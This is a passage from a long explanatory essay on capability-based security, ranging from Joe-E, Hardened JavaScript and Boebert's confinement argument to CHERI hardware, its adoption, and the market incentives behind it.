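Few developers benefited from this work. They had to identify every permission their program needed, including those needed by its libraries. Granting a permission to a library often meant also granting it to the application that called the library. Mullan also said that the checks were often unacceptably slow, and they were off by default for programs started from the command line. In Mullan and Buckley's experience, most of the few applications that used the Security Manager granted their code every permission.

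The threats had also changed. Java no longer supported applets, and many attacks now use malicious data instead of malicious code. The Security Manager couldn't address 19 of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses on a 2020 industry list. The maintainers recommended restricting whole Java programs from outside, with containers or mechanisms such as seccomp.

These arguments come from people who wanted to stop maintaining the feature, but other projects' decisions support their claim that it was little used. Tomcat, Ant and several other projects dropped support for it after 2021. The maintainers also noted that the warnings in Java 17 had caused hardly any discussion. That is weaker evidence, because organisations that relied on the Security Manager could have stayed on an older version.

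Containers also don't replace the Security Manager for plug-ins, which run inside another program. When the maintainers proposed the change for Java 24, Loïc Mathieu asked for a way to stop a plug-in from starting processes or opening files outside one directory (quoted in Buckley, 2024, *JEP proposed to target JDK 24*). The proposal had already ruled out a replacement.

Capabilities would have made many of these permission checks unnecessary, but somebody would still have had to examine every new library method to see whether it gave out authority. Oracle's engineers found a similar burden too great even though they controlled the library. Joe-E's developers would have had to keep up with the same growing library without controlling it.

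### Caja and Hardened JavaScript

Capability designers have less to tame in JavaScript because the language itself has no way to open a file or a network connection. Programs get these abilities from objects supplied by the browser or other host, so a host can remove most of the ambient authority by not supplying those objects.

Google's Caja project let a web page include scripts from people its owner didn't trust. Unlike Joe-E, it tried to support existing code, which it translated into Cajita, its own capability-secure subset of JavaScript. Scripts on a web page also need to change what the page displays, so Caja had to provide a safe substitute for the browser's large and changing set of functions for doing this. Google retired Caja in January 2021. By then it had stopped keeping the project up to date, and researchers had reported several vulnerabilities.

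Hardened JavaScript grew out of the same line of work and needs no translation. At startup, it freezes the built-in objects that all JavaScript code shares, so no script can alter them to affect another. It then runs each piece of code in a compartment that contains only the objects the compartment's creator supplied. Some existing libraries fail because they try to modify the built-in objects, but many can run unchanged.

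The best-known users of Hardened JavaScript deal in digital money. Agoric, a company Miller co-founded, built a platform on it for smart contracts, which are programs that hold and exchange assets. In July 2026 Miller cited Agoric on the cap-talk mailing list as an example of capability-based commerce. MetaMask, a cryptocurrency wallet, used Hardened JavaScript for extensions written by other developers. Both run code from strangers near valuable assets. Ordinary web pages still give the scripts they include full access to the page.

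### The language or the libraries

KeyKOS and Fuchsia required customers to change operating systems, so it's hard to tell how much each obstacle contributed to their limited adoption. E was an unfamiliar language with an unusual way of handling concurrency. Joe-E required no new operating system, hardware, compiler or syntax, but it still didn't enter common use, which suggests that an unfamiliar language was not the main obstacle.

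Mettler and colleagues summarise Joe-E in eight restrictions. Six are language rules that a tool can check automatically. The other two require taming Java's libraries, which takes human judgement and must continue as long as the libraries grow. The flaws in E's taming, the small part of Java available to Joe-E, and the work that wore out the Security Manager's maintainers all suggest that libraries were the greater difficulty. JavaScript fits this explanation too, since Hardened JavaScript started with little to tame, while Caja had to keep up with the browser.

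Limited library support doesn't fully explain Joe-E's low adoption. It was a small university project whose designers expected programmers to need training, and nobody tested whether a fully tamed Java library would have attracted more users. Java programmers could also have used Joe-E for small plug-ins that needed few libraries, but there is little sign that they did.

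## Unfamiliar ideas and mistaken objections

Joe-E's designers expected most programmers to need training in capability design. Some supporters go further and blame misunderstanding for much of capabilities' limited adoption. This explanation combines the claim that security experts rejected capabilities because of mistaken objections with the claim that ordinary developers found the ideas too strange to learn. The two claims need different evidence.

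To rebut the experts' objections, Miller and colleagues collected them from twenty years of research papers. Critics had argued that capabilities are equivalent to access control lists, can't enforce confinement, and can't be revoked. Each objection is correct for some meaning of the word "capability".

### Equivalence with access lists

In 1971 Lampson described permissions as a table, the access matrix, with a row for each subject (a user or program) and a column for each resource. Each cell lists what that subject may do with that resource. An access control list is one column of the table, stored with the resource. A list of capabilities is one row, stored with the subject. Since all the lists of either kind together contain the whole table, many people concluded that the two approaches differ only in where the system stores permissions. Miller and colleagues report, with his permission,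 that David Wagner, later one of Joe-E's designers, believed something close to this until one of them convinced him otherwise.

The argument holds for a snapshot of the table but does not cover how the entries change. On a typical access-list system, someone who can edit a file's list can grant access to any user, whereas a KeyKOS program can pass on only the keys it holds, and only to programs it can already reach. The table also does not show two differences described earlier. Access lists in practice name user accounts instead of individual programs, and they keep a file's name separate from the permission to use it.

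Miller and colleagues concede that the table itself doesn't require all these differences. Lampson's version allowed individual processes as subjects, though they knew of no access-list system that did. Their reply therefore refutes the claim of equivalence for the systems people have built, but not for the table itself.

### Boebert's attack on confinement

W. E. Boebert argued in 1984 that no unmodified capability machine could enforce a standard rule for protecting classified information. Under this rule, a program may read only material at or below its own security level and write only to material at or above it. A program cleared for secrets can then read public documents but can't copy secrets into them.

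Miller and colleagues explain his attack with two programs, Alice at the low level and Bob at the high level, and two areas of memory, Low and High. A trusted authority gives each program exactly the capabilities that the rule allows.

1. Alice has a capability to write to Low. She stores a copy of it in Low itself.
2. Bob reads Low, as the rule permits, and obtains the capability.
3. Bob reads a secret from High and uses Alice's capability to write it into Low, where she can read it.

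The attack works only if Alice can store a capability anywhere she can store data. KeyKOS, EROS and E keep capabilities separate from data. There, the authority can issue separate permissions for moving data and moving capabilities, and let capabilities move only within a single level. Bob can still read data from Low, but Alice cannot pass him her capability. This design still meets Boebert's definition of an unmodified capability machine.

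Boebert's result does hold for systems where a capability is just a secret number, because a program can copy the number wherever it can write. Some of these systems added defences. E's references between machines have the same weakness, since they are sent as data.

KeyKOS had been running customers' programs for well over a year when Boebert published his argument. In his 1988 thesis, Paul Karger attributed to capability systems "a fundamental inability to solve the confinement problem", but eight pages later he explained that KeyKOS achieves confinement with factories.

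A 1997 paper on Java security by Dan Wallach and others made the more careful objection that two programs that can exchange references can share their capabilities without the system's involvement. Miller and colleagues replied that the system can control whether the programs can communicate at all. This is a good answer when the programs can stay apart, but it helps less when they have to exchange some capabilities and not others. In that case, someone has to put a trusted program between them.

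Shapiro and Weber proved that their model of EROS could enforce confinement, but the proof didn't cover the code. Shapiro (2004) said in a talk in Cambridge that the confinement mechanism was verified but that the implementation was not and wouldn't be.

### Taking access back

As late as 2001, a paper by Ajay Chander, Drew Dean and John Mitchell described revocation as "infeasible" when capabilities are unforgeable references. Nobody else can remove a capability once Bob holds it, but Alice can instead give him Redell's intermediate object, a forwarder that passes on his messages until she disables it. If Bob has shared the forwarder with Ted, Ted loses access at the same time.

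Alice has to plan for this, because she can't put a forwarder in front of a capability she has already handed over. Rajunas and colleagues also warned that cutting a connection may not be enough if keys can pass through it, because Bob may already have received a direct key.

Forwarders also work only when there is a message to intercept. CHERI puts capabilities in the processor, so a program can use one to read memory directly, without sending a message. *Capstone* (2023), which proposes an alternative processor design, argues that CHERI-style capabilities generally cannot be revoked once delegated. The old objection is therefore wrong about KeyKOS but still matters for some hardware.

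Miller and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to three different pictures of a capability.

| Objection | Capabilities as rows of a table | Capabilities as keys that anyone can copy | Capabilities as object references |
|---|---|---|---|
| They are equivalent to access lists | True of a snapshot only | False, because a program must choose which key to use | False |
| They can't enforce confinement | True unless further rules limit sharing | True, because the holder can give a copy to anyone | False if the system controls who can communicate |
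| They can't be revoked | True unless the system allows forwarders | True, because a key opens its lock directly | False if a forwarder is in place |

Comparing capabilities to keys or tickets, as Saltzer and Schroeder did in 1975, makes them easy to explain. It also suggests that anyone can pass a copy of a capability to anyone else, which isn't how KeyKOS or E works.

Peter Gutmann (2015), a security researcher at the University of Auckland, criticized the rebuttal, writing that anyone can "demolish" myths by picking examples carefully and proposing theoretical solutions that needn't work in practice. This seems unfair on confinement, because by 1986 KeyKOS programmers were creating almost all their objects with factories, the system's confinement mechanism. His case is stronger on the question of who has access to what, which Miller and colleagues barely discuss.

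The mistaken objections influenced research. Miller and colleagues report that some researchers cited them as reasons to avoid capabilities and others added unnecessary checks to their designs. There is much less evidence that the objections influenced buyers. Ann Hardy recalled customers who weren't asking for security at all, rather than customers who had studied KeyKOS and believed Boebert.

### Finding out who has access

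Saltzer and Schroeder's complaint that administrators can't easily list who may use a resource has held up better than the three objections. US military policy required such records, and the KeyKOS tool for producing them was still unfinished in 1986.

The argument continued in 2015, when Nico Williams wrote on a cryptography mailing list that administrators can audit access lists, but auditing capabilities requires examining the running state of entire systems. In *Do capabilities work?*, Arcieri (2015) replied that this assumed a system without confinement or revocation. The reply is only partly convincing. Confinement limits where a capability could have gone, and revocation can cut off every holder at once, but neither gives an auditor a list of who holds a capability.

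Access lists also reveal less than they seem to. An entry for Ann doesn't show which of her programs will use the file. An administrator who checked the permissions on Tymshare's billing file wouldn't have learned that any customer could overwrite it through the compiler. But most organisations want to see a list of people, and Miller and colleagues themselves say access lists appeal to administrators because they can identify and reason about the people on them.

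Everyday administration raises similar questions. Lecture slides from Purdue University say that capabilities resolve the confused deputy problem, but also raise the questions of how one user would share files with another and whether the roles of programmers and administrators might become mixed. A capability system can let a user share a file by sending someone a capability to it, but somebody has to build a convenient way to do this.

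### How Linux came to use the word for something else

Many Linux users first met the word "capability" as the name for the POSIX administrator privileges mentioned earlier. The name came from an attempt to standardise Unix security, which began in 1986 with a draft from AT&T. According to Casey Schaufler (1999), the standard's last technical editor, the effort moved to the POSIX organisation about a year later and became "a giant design committee" of suppliers and customers.

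On traditional Unix, the administrator account, root, can bypass every restriction. An IEEE committee wanted to divide this power so that a backup program, for example, could read every file without being able to change them. Its *Draft Standard for Information Technology—Portable Operating System Interface (POSIX)* (1997) defines a capability as an attribute of a process that helps determine whether it may perform a restricted action. According to the draft, "privilege" was the common word for such a mechanism, but the committee rejected it because it had another meaning internationally and would cause confusion.

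IEEE withdrew the POSIX.1e draft after its seventeenth version. Schaufler explained in *Posix.1e?* (2002) that only SGI and IBM still cared enough to continue, and IBM wouldn't pay for travel. Computer companies had lost interest in standards around 1995, and the project also lost the draft's source text for a year. Ts'o added in *Government-Issue UNIX?* (2025) that there was too little commercial demand for a secure Unix.

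Linux adopted the design anyway. In *Linux-Privs*, Morgan (1997) set out to follow the draft as closely as possible without open access to its text. When a Linux program tries to set the clock, the kernel checks whether its process has a flag called CAP_SYS_TIME. A program can't derive a weaker version of the flag. In *Linux Capabilities FAQ 0.2*, Tobotras (1999) admitted that the name "can be confusing" and began by explaining its two meanings.

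Developers had already complained about the use of the name "capabilities" for POSIX privileges. A kernel developer signing as "mingo" (1998) answered one complaint by saying that the POSIX group had been first to propose something Linux could use, so "they got the naming fun". Tidswell (2000), in *'capabilities' or a plea for consistent terminology*, asked FreeBSD security developers to say "privileges" instead. Another developer replied that the meaning should be obvious from context.

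Mark Wood (1998), a lead system programmer, wrote to the Linux kernel mailing list that POSIX capabilities seemed to be like access lists, while "pure capabilities" seemed to be like the privilege flags on VMS, an older system. He had them nearly the wrong way round, but he suspected as much and asked for something to read on the subject.

The Linux feature may also have given capabilities a poor reputation. In *RFC: capabilities(7): notes for kernel developers* (2016), one contributor estimated that about a third of the kernel's capability checks were for one flag, CAP_SYS_ADMIN, which is so broad that a program with it might as well be root. Someone who knew only this feature could reasonably conclude that capabilities were a failed attempt to divide up administrator powers. But the confusion arose too late to affect KeyKOS, and it probably wouldn't have stopped anyone who had read Capsicum's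 manual from using Capsicum.

### How hard capabilities are to learn

There appears to be no good controlled study of how long developers take to learn capability programming, or how their mistakes compare with those of developers using access lists. Alhindi and Hallett's trial with seven programmers tested seccomp, which isn't a capability system. Most of the evidence is remarks by people who designed capability systems.

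KeyKOS was unfamiliar to Unix developers in several ways, so its reception is weak evidence about any one of them. Bomberger and colleagues listed capabilities among three KeyKOS ideas that were unfamiliar to most Unix developers. They wrote that the single-level store, where programs never save files to disk, required "a fundamental shift in perspective" from developers. Unix developers also objected to the prototype's many processes, which was a separate complaint from any about capabilities.

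Vocabulary caused some of the trouble. Newcomers found the KeyKOS terms confusing and suggested more standard ones. Rajunas and colleagues, who reported these complaints, answered that no standard existed, since Intel called its capabilities "access descriptors" and IBM called them "pointers". They conceded that "domain creator creator" was an unfortunate name.

Programmers can find capabilities unfamiliar without finding them difficult. Unix programmers pass file descriptors between programs, and Java programmers pass objects to the code that needs them, often without hearing either described as a capability. But they haven't practised designing a whole program so that each part receives only the authority it needs. CHERI teams have reported skills shortages, but those may reflect how few people have used the hardware.

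### What Rust developers learned, and why

Rust, a programming language first released in stable form in 2015, shows that developers will learn unfamiliar rules. Each value in a Rust program has one owner. If a function hands a list over to another function, the compiler won't let the first function use it again. A function can instead lend the list to any number of readers or to a single writer, but not both at once. These rules forbid patterns that C and Java programmers use every day, and beginners often complain that the compiler keeps rejecting their code. Rust has spread anyway, and the Linux kernel has included support for it since 2022.

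In return, developers get memory safety without a garbage collector, the background process that reclaims unused memory in languages such as Java and can slow a program down. The rules also prevent data races, in which two parts of a program use the same data at once and at least one changes it. Memory errors and data races are both hard to find by testing, so a Rust developer avoids some long debugging sessions even if nobody ever attacks the program.

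Joe-E's verifier also reported violations while programmers were writing code, and its rules arguably departed less from ordinary Java. But its main benefits were making code easier to review and limiting the damage from a malicious or faulty component. Developers might not notice these benefits in daily work, while the missing libraries were obvious from the start. Rust programmers can call existing C libraries and mark sections of code as "unsafe" to do things the compiler can't check. This weakens the guarantees but lets a team adopt the language one component at a time.

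Rust had far more money and many more contributors than Joe-E or E, and many people chose to learn it, so its success doesn't show that capability design is equally easy to learn. Still, that success makes it unlikely that unfamiliarity alone would have kept developers away from capabilities for fifty years if learning them had made everyday programming noticeably easier.

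## CHERI: capabilities in the processor

Cambridge University built an early capability computer, CAP, in the 1970s, but it remained a research machine. Intel's capability processor, the iAPX 432, failed commercially and did much to give capability hardware a reputation for being slow. CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions), a more recent design, adds capabilities to ordinary processors so that existing C and C++ programs can use them after being recompiled.

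### Why the Intel 432 was slow

Robert Colwell, who analysed the Intel 432 for his 1985 thesis, called it "a wonderful research project masquerading as a bad product". The 432 consisted of three chips, two for the main processor and one for input and output. Programs reached memory through capabilities, and Colwell noted that Intel also made processes and even the physical processors into objects, with records that software could read.

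The computer designer Gordon Bell thought it obvious that the Intel 432 was slow because it cached only four recently used addresses and had to work through seven levels of tables to find any other. Colwell simulated the design and didn't see this effect. According to Smotherman's *Intel 432 (1975-1985)*, Colwell and his co-authors found that weak compilers reduced the machine's throughput by 25 to 35%, and poor choices in the instruction set reduced it by another 5 to 10%. Neither problem had anything to do with capabilities. The researchers also thought that wider connections between the chips and more storage inside the processor would have helped.

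Colwell concluded that the 432 was slow because Intel "got some basic things wrong". But even with those mistakes fixed, he and his co-authors expected the 432's style of object orientation to make programs run two to three times slower. The mistakes made the 432 terrible, but even a well-made version might have been hard to sell. According to Hackaday's *Just How Bad Was The Intel IAPX432?* (2026), a hobbyist built a computer around the chips, and the benchmark results suggest that the 432 didn't entirely deserve its reputation.

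### What a CHERI capability contains

Cambridge and the research institute SRI International started CHERI in 2010 with DARPA funding. Robert Watson, one of Capsicum's designers, is among its leaders. *CHERI* (Watson, Chisnall and colleagues, 2024) notes that earlier capability systems often required new languages or entirely new software. CHERI's designers instead extended conventional instruction sets and kept C, C++ and Unix.

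C programs find data in memory through pointers, which on an ordinary processor are just numeric addresses. CHERI replaces pointers with capabilities, which contain:

- the address
- bounds, which mark the start and end of the memory the capability covers
- permissions, such as reading, writing or executing
- a tag, one extra bit that shows whether the capability is valid

The tag works like the extra bit that Saltzer and Schroeder described in 1975, and programs can't address it directly. When the processor starts, it creates a few capabilities that cover all of memory, and every later capability derives from one of these. A program can narrow a capability's bounds or remove permissions, but if it tries to widen the bounds or add permissions, the result has no tag.

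Storing the start, the end and the address in full would make pointers about four times their usual size, which Watson and colleagues considered unworkable. CHERI compresses the bounds so that a capability is twice as large as a normal pointer, or 128 bits on a 64-bit processor. The compression resembles scientific notation, with a few significant digits and a scale. CHERIoT, a version for small devices, fits everything except the tag into 64 bits. The layout published by the CHERIoT Platform (2023) has 32 bits for the address, 6 for permissions and 22 for the bounds. Compressed bounds can be exact for small objects but have to fall on round numbers for large ones, so the memory allocator sometimes adds padding.

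A CHERI capability stores bounds and permissions with the address, so the processor doesn't have to look them up in tables as the 432 did. It can check them while it computes which memory to access.

### A 16-byte buffer

Suppose a C program requests 16 bytes to hold a user's name, and the allocator finds space at address 4096.

1. The allocator returns a capability with the address 4096, permission to read and write, and bounds that run from 4096 up to but not including 4112. Its tag is on.
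2. The user enters a name with 17 characters, and the programmer forgot to check the length. The program writes the first 16 characters to addresses 4096 to 4111. The processor checks each write against the bounds and allows it.
3. The program moves the pointer on to 4112. CHERI permits this, because C programs often point just past the end of an array without using what is there.
4. The program tries to write byte 17. The address is outside the bounds, so the processor raises an exception and memory doesn't change. On an ordinary processor, the character would have overwritten whatever came after the buffer.
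5. An attacker now tries to forge a pointer, by tricking the program into storing the integer 4112 where it normally keeps a pointer. The write turns the tag off. When the program tries to use the value as a pointer, the processor finds no tag and raises another exception.

The attacker had the right address but no capability to it, like the Tymshare user who knew the name of the billing file. Overwriting part of a genuine capability doesn't work either, because that also removes the tag.

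The protection is only as precise as the bounds. If the buffer were one field in a larger record and the capability covered the whole record, a write to byte 17 could still damage the next field. CHERI can narrow the bounds to a single field, but that would break C programs that use a pointer to one field to calculate where the rest of the record is.

### Freed memory

Bounds don't help when a program frees a buffer but keeps a pointer to it. If the allocator gives the same memory to another part of the program, the old capability still works and reaches that part's data. Since CHERI has no central table of capabilities, the system can't revoke the old capability by deleting its entry.

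The allocator quarantines freed memory instead of reusing it immediately. A sweep then searches the rest of memory for capabilities that point to the quarantined areas and clears their tags, after which the allocator can safely reuse those areas. Microsoft's processor design for CHERIoT has hardware to support this. It uses one bit for every eight bytes of heap memory, the memory that programs request as they run, to record whether the program has freed it. The processor checks that bit whenever a program loads a capability, so it can block stale pointers before the sweep reaches them.

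This partly answers *Capstone*'s objection that CHERI capabilities generally can't be revoked once delegated. A sweep can remove every capability to a freed object, but it can't withdraw access from one recipient while others keep theirs. On larger machines it also doesn't cover the stack, the short-lived memory functions use while they run.

### Memory safety and compartmentalisation

Memory safety contains programming mistakes like the one in the buffer example, but a program written to do harm can pass every memory check. CheriBSD, the version of FreeBSD for CHERI, keeps the normal Unix interface, so a recompiled Solitaire game can still call open() on Ann's email.

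Compartmentalisation is meant for code that might be malicious or taken over by an attacker. A photo program could run its image decoder in a compartment with capabilities only to the compressed file and the memory for the finished picture. The decoder couldn't read the program's passwords, even though it runs in the same process. To call the decoder, the program would use a sealed capability, which lets it enter the compartment at a fixed point but not read the memory inside. With Capsicum, the program would have to run the decoder in a separate process.

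CHERI's memory safety is much more mature than its compartmentalisation. Watson and colleagues reported in 2024 that developers had adapted nearly 100 million lines of open-source code for memory safety, but listed compartmentalisation under future work. CheriBSD could already place libraries in separate compartments, and Cambridge's CHERI Research Centre now runs its website on a compartmentalised web server. CHERIoT is further ahead with compartmentalisation because its designers wrote a small operating system around compartments from the start, without having to support Unix programs.

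CHERI has therefore come closest to wide use as a way to protect memory, the role that least changes how programs get authority. Its capabilities control access to memory, but on a Unix system they leave programs' ambient authority over files unchanged.

### How many lines need changing

In a 2021 pilot study, Watson, Ben Laurie and Alexander Richardson adapted about six million lines of desktop software to CHERI's memory safety. This took three staff-months and changes to 0.026% of the lines, or roughly 1,600. The FreeBSD kernel needed a larger share of its lines changed, 1.4%, because kernels manage memory themselves. Old C code that stores pointers in integer variables also caused problems, since most integer types have no room for a pointer's bounds and permissions.

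These figures are far lower than Capsicum's for gzip, but the comparison is biased in CHERI's favor, because Capsicum reduced gzip's authority and the desktop study didn't try to reduce any program's authority. The people who did the work had also helped design CHERI.

By late 2023, CheriBSD offered about 10,000 memory-safe packages, compared with 24,000 compiled for ordinary Arm processors. Some of the 10,000 had passed extensive tests, and others were known only to compile. The memory-safe packages did not include Firefox, Chromium or the main Java and JavaScript systems. Users could still run the ordinary versions on the same machine, without CHERI's protection.

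Adoption may be easier still on small devices. *Sonata* (van der Maas, 2025) reports that 147,000 lines of networking code ran on CHERIoT unmodified, with 6,000 lines of wrapper code. In a talk published by InfoQ, one of CHERIoT's designers said that embedded developers consider recompiling everything routine, but turn vendors away if told to rewrite twenty years of C.

### Speed on Morello

Arm built Morello, the first large CHERI processor, by modifying its Neoverse N1, a design common in cloud computing. Watson and colleagues give two estimates of how much CHERI slows Morello down, using part of SPECint 2006, a standard benchmark suite.

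The lowest measured slowdown, 5.7%, came from a modified version of the chip running on reprogrammable hardware. Arm had only a year for prototyping, and the finished chip had flaws unrelated to the idea of capabilities. For example, it predicted the bounds of capabilities poorly, and some of its internal queues were the wrong size. The researchers adjusted the queues in the modified version and compiled the programs in a way that avoided the prediction problem.

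Running programs with 128-bit pointers on the ordinary Neoverse N1 gave an estimated slowdown of 1.8 to 3.0% for a more mature processor. This test measures the effect of larger pointers without Morello's flaws. Larger pointers take up more of the processor's fast memory, so programs that use many of them slow down most.

Both figures cover bounds checks but not the sweeps for freed memory, and both come from the people who designed CHERI and Morello. Still, a slowdown of a few per cent is much smaller than the two- or threefold slowdown that Colwell's group expected from an improved 432.

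### Chip area

Extra circuits make a chip larger and more expensive. *Area Comparison of CHERIoT and PMP in Ibex* (Riedel, van der Maas and colleagues, 2025) compares the area of circuit layouts generated for three versions of Ibex, a small processor core that the non-profit company lowRISC maintains. Area is measured in gates, where one gate is the size of a simple logic element.

| Version of Ibex | Size in thousands of gates | Increase in the core | Estimated increase in a whole chip |
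|---|---|---|---|
| No memory protection | 57 | | |
| Conventional protection (PMP) | 81 | 42% | 0.6% |
| CHERIoT | 90 | 57% | about 1% |

Physical memory protection (PMP) lets software set access rules for a limited number of memory regions, 16 in this test, while CHERIoT sets them for every pointer. The core with CHERIoT was 11% larger than the one with PMP, mainly because capabilities need wider registers. A manufacturer that already includes PMP would therefore need little extra chip area to use CHERIoT instead.

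The whole-chip estimates are for Earl Grey, a security chip in which the plain Ibex core occupies about 1.4% of the area. Most of the chip's logic is for encryption and other security functions. On a simpler chip, the processor and CHERIoT's overhead would both be larger shares of the total.

### Fifteen defence teams

The best evidence on how outsiders cope with CHERI comes from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which gave Morello boards and up to a year's funding to 15 teams from companies and universities. Each team chose its own software to port, and the projects included a smart camera, drone flight controls, vehicle monitoring, a web stack, a Python interpreter and an operating system kernel. Only one team had extensive experience with CHERI.

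Faily (2025), in *Biting the CHERI bullet*, analysed the teams' final reports and sorted their difficulties into six groups.

| What held teams up | Example |
|---|---|
| Dependencies | CheriBSD lacked versions of numpy and scipy, two widely used Python packages |
| Scarce knowledge | Guides were out of date, scattered across several sites and sometimes inconsistent |
| Missing tools | A debugger couldn't match crashes inside compartments to the source code, so one team had to rely on printed messages |
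| Technical debt | A build tool used the size of pointers to guess whether a machine was 32-bit or 64-bit, and 128-bit pointers broke it |
| Performance | A popular networking framework at times lost 35% of its throughput |
| Unstable platform | Old bugs in FreeBSD's drivers triggered CHERI exceptions that crashed the kernel |

These problems slowed most teams down, and many had to scale back their plans. But the code changes were usually small. One team adapted a library of 216,650 lines by changing 39 lines and adding ten to the build tools. That is about 0.02%, close to the rate in the desktop study. Faily warned that line counts are a poor measure of effort, since finding the affected lines could take a long time. Zaborski found much the same when adapting FreeBSD programs to Capsicum.

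Teams also found bugs in their own software that other tools had missed. One team thought programs were worth testing on Morello even if they would eventually run on ordinary processors.

Faily identified five ways that porting could introduce new weaknesses. Compartments might leak information through shared C++ objects. Programs might fail to release the memory they use to manage compartments. A pointer to freed memory might still have a valid capability. The compiler's default settings gave up some protection for compatibility. Finally, faulty tools might push developers into unsafe workarounds, and one team couldn't tell whether an error was a bug or a security feature. These are potential vulnerabilities, not demonstrated attacks. None of the teams had made security its explicit goal, and few tested security beyond trying some out-of-bounds accesses.

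An exception can also be dangerous. Stopping a program is usually better than letting an attacker control it, but not if the program is flying a drone. Developers have to decide how the system will recover.

Some of Faily's criticism goes too far. He wrote that CHERI doesn't protect against the use of freed memory and that there were no plans to add this, but CheriBSD already protected ordinary programs, though not its kernel, and CHERIoT has this protection in hardware. He also calculated that CHERI by default addresses only two of the ten most important kinds of software weakness. This is compatible with the finding by Microsoft's security team that full CHERI protection would have stopped more than two-thirds of the memory-safety vulnerabilities it studied, because Faily's list includes many weaknesses unrelated to memory.

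Since Morello was experimental, some of the instability was to be expected. The shortage of knowledge and ported libraries may last longer. Joe-E faced the same kind of obstacle, but CHERI's developers can recompile most libraries instead of reviewing them method by method, as Joe-E's had to.

### The hardware in late 2026

Morello is still a prototype. Arm announced it in 2019 and shipped boards in 2022, but made only a limited number of them. Commercial work on CHERI has concentrated on much smaller processors, where a manufacturer often controls all the software.

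Microsoft's *What's the smallest variety of CHERI?* (2022) introduced CHERIoT, which began as a research project at the company. Microsoft later released the project's modified Ibex core as open source, and several companies now maintain the platform. They released version 1.0 of the specification in November 2025, nearly a year after the last change to the instruction set. CHERIoT Platform's *CHERIoT 1.0 Released!* promises years of support for this version, which matters to anyone designing a chip around it.

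The first CHERIoT chip, ICENI, came back from the factory in time for an announcement in March 2026. It runs at up to 250 MHz. Its maker, SCI Semiconductor, had been aiming for 2024. The company, co-founded by David Chisnall, who helped design CHERIoT, had orders worth more than £2 million by September, according to Today's Startup News' *SCI Semiconductor Raises £5M as Its Memory-Safe Chip Goes From Concept* (2026). ICENI takes CHERI to the second level of the adoption scale, a product in a niche.

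Microsoft's own plans are less clear. In 2023 it was only considering CHERIoT-Ibex, its version of the core, for products. The CHERI Alliance, an industry group, certified the core on 26 March 2026, according to its *CHERIoT* (2026). Researchers at Oxford had proved that the core follows the specification, and a second team had proved that it enforces CHERI's rules, apart from possible timing leaks when it uses a cache. The certificate covers a design that other companies can build into chips, not a Microsoft device. The CHERI Research Centre lists a May 2026 Microsoft blog post about the company's use of CHERI, but the listing doesn't name a product.

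A larger test may come from OpenTitan, the open-source project behind Earl Grey, a chip design that already ships in Chromebooks. lowRISC's *OpenTitan Earl Grey 2 to support CHERI and PQC* (2026) announced that the next version will include CHERIoT as an option. Customers with certified software can leave CHERIoT off without having to change anything. Design work will continue into the first half of 2027.

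For larger processors, much depends on RISC-V, an open instruction set that any company can use. A draft CHERI standard for RISC-V had reached version 0.9.5 by April 2025 but had not been ratified (Kurd, 2025, *CHERI-RISC-V Standardisation*). It was under architecture review that November, and the CHERI Research Centre still lists it as work in progress in 2026. Compiler support is also at an early stage. *Introduce RVY extension feature* (Richardson, Clarke and Vesely, 2026) proposed the first pieces for LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools, in January 2026. Until then, CHERI developers had relied on modified copies of LLVM that they had to keep up to date themselves.

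CHERIoT 1.0 came out before the standard was ready, so its instructions don't fully match the draft. Its developers plan to base version 2.0 on the common standard and keep it source-compatible with 1.0, so software written for ICENI should only need recompiling for the new chips.

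## Who pays and who benefits: market incentives

An effective protection with low overhead can still fail to sell if the people who would pay for it aren't the ones who would benefit. Most software needs few changes to run on CHERI, and a mature CHERI processor should be only a few per cent slower than an ordinary one, but in 2024 no phone maker was willing to order a CHERI processor. KeyKOS met similar indifference in the 1980s.

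### Three separate market failures

Buyers usually can't see how secure a product is. Suppose two internet cameras cost £80 and £85, and only the £85 one has a memory-safe chip. A shopper can compare picture quality but can't test whether a stranger could take over the camera, and both are advertised as secure. Most people buy the cheaper one, so the company that paid for the better chip loses sales. Watson, Baldwin and colleagues (2025) point out in *It is time to standardize principles and practices for software memory safety* that vendors also struggle to assess how much a stronger protection would add.

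An accurate label on the box would solve that problem, but it wouldn't make anyone pay for harm to other people. Criminals often use hijacked cameras to flood websites with traffic. The camera keeps working, so its owner has little reason to spend £5 to protect a stranger's website, and the manufacturer doesn't pay for the damage either. Economists call such a cost an externality. *CHERI adoption and diffusion research* (2024), a study by the consultancy RSM for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, similarly found that the people who suffer from breaches are typically not the ones who choose the security features.

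Even if buyers understood security and manufacturers paid for all the harm they caused, chip makers might still wait for software before building a new processor, while software makers waited for the processor.

Companies do pay for security, and they spend a lot on add-on products. Watson and colleagues see this spending as a symptom of the market's failure to produce secure software. It is also consistent with the waiting problem, because a company can install an add-on without waiting for anyone else to change a chip.

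### The waiting game

A small game with invented numbers illustrates this waiting. A chip maker decides whether to build a CHERI processor, and a software maker decides whether to adapt its programs. The chip maker risks 6 units of money and the software maker only 1, since adapting programs is fairly cheap. In each cell, the chip maker's profit comes first.

| | Software maker adapts | Software maker waits |
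|---|---|---|
| **Chip maker builds** | 4, 3 | −6, 0 |
| **Chip maker waits** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

Both firms do best if both go ahead. But if both are waiting, neither can gain by going ahead alone, so they can keep waiting indefinitely.

Each firm's decision depends on how likely it thinks the other is to move. If the chip maker thinks the software will be written with probability *p*, building the chip earns it 4*p* − 6(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only when *p* is above 60%. The software maker has less to lose, so it comes out ahead on average as long as the chance of the chip being built is above 25%.

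A subsidy can break the deadlock. If the government pays the software maker slightly more than 1 to adapt its programs, it will do so whatever the chip maker does. The chip maker can then count on the software and earn 4 by building the chip. Subsidizing the chip maker first would take more than 6. Once both products are selling, neither firm wants to withdraw, and the subsidy can end.

Government funding for software works only if buyers will pay for the result. If they can't see the benefit, and the chip maker loses 1 even when the software is ready, it will wait no matter how much software the government funds. If a purchasing rule limits public bodies to memory-safe equipment, and those sales are worth 5 to the chip maker, its profit returns to 4. Both firms could still wait, so the government might also need a subsidy or a binding advance order.

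Real projects involve more than two parties. PA Consulting runs a programme for DSIT to get CHERI into products, and *CHERI Secure by Design Managed Deployment Programme* (Ravishankar, 2026) lists the parties that have to act together: chip vendors, equipment makers, integrators, equipment owners and regulators. If a chip maker depends on five other organisations, each with an independent 90% chance of being ready, the chance that all five are ready is about 59%, just under the 60% the chip maker needs in the game.

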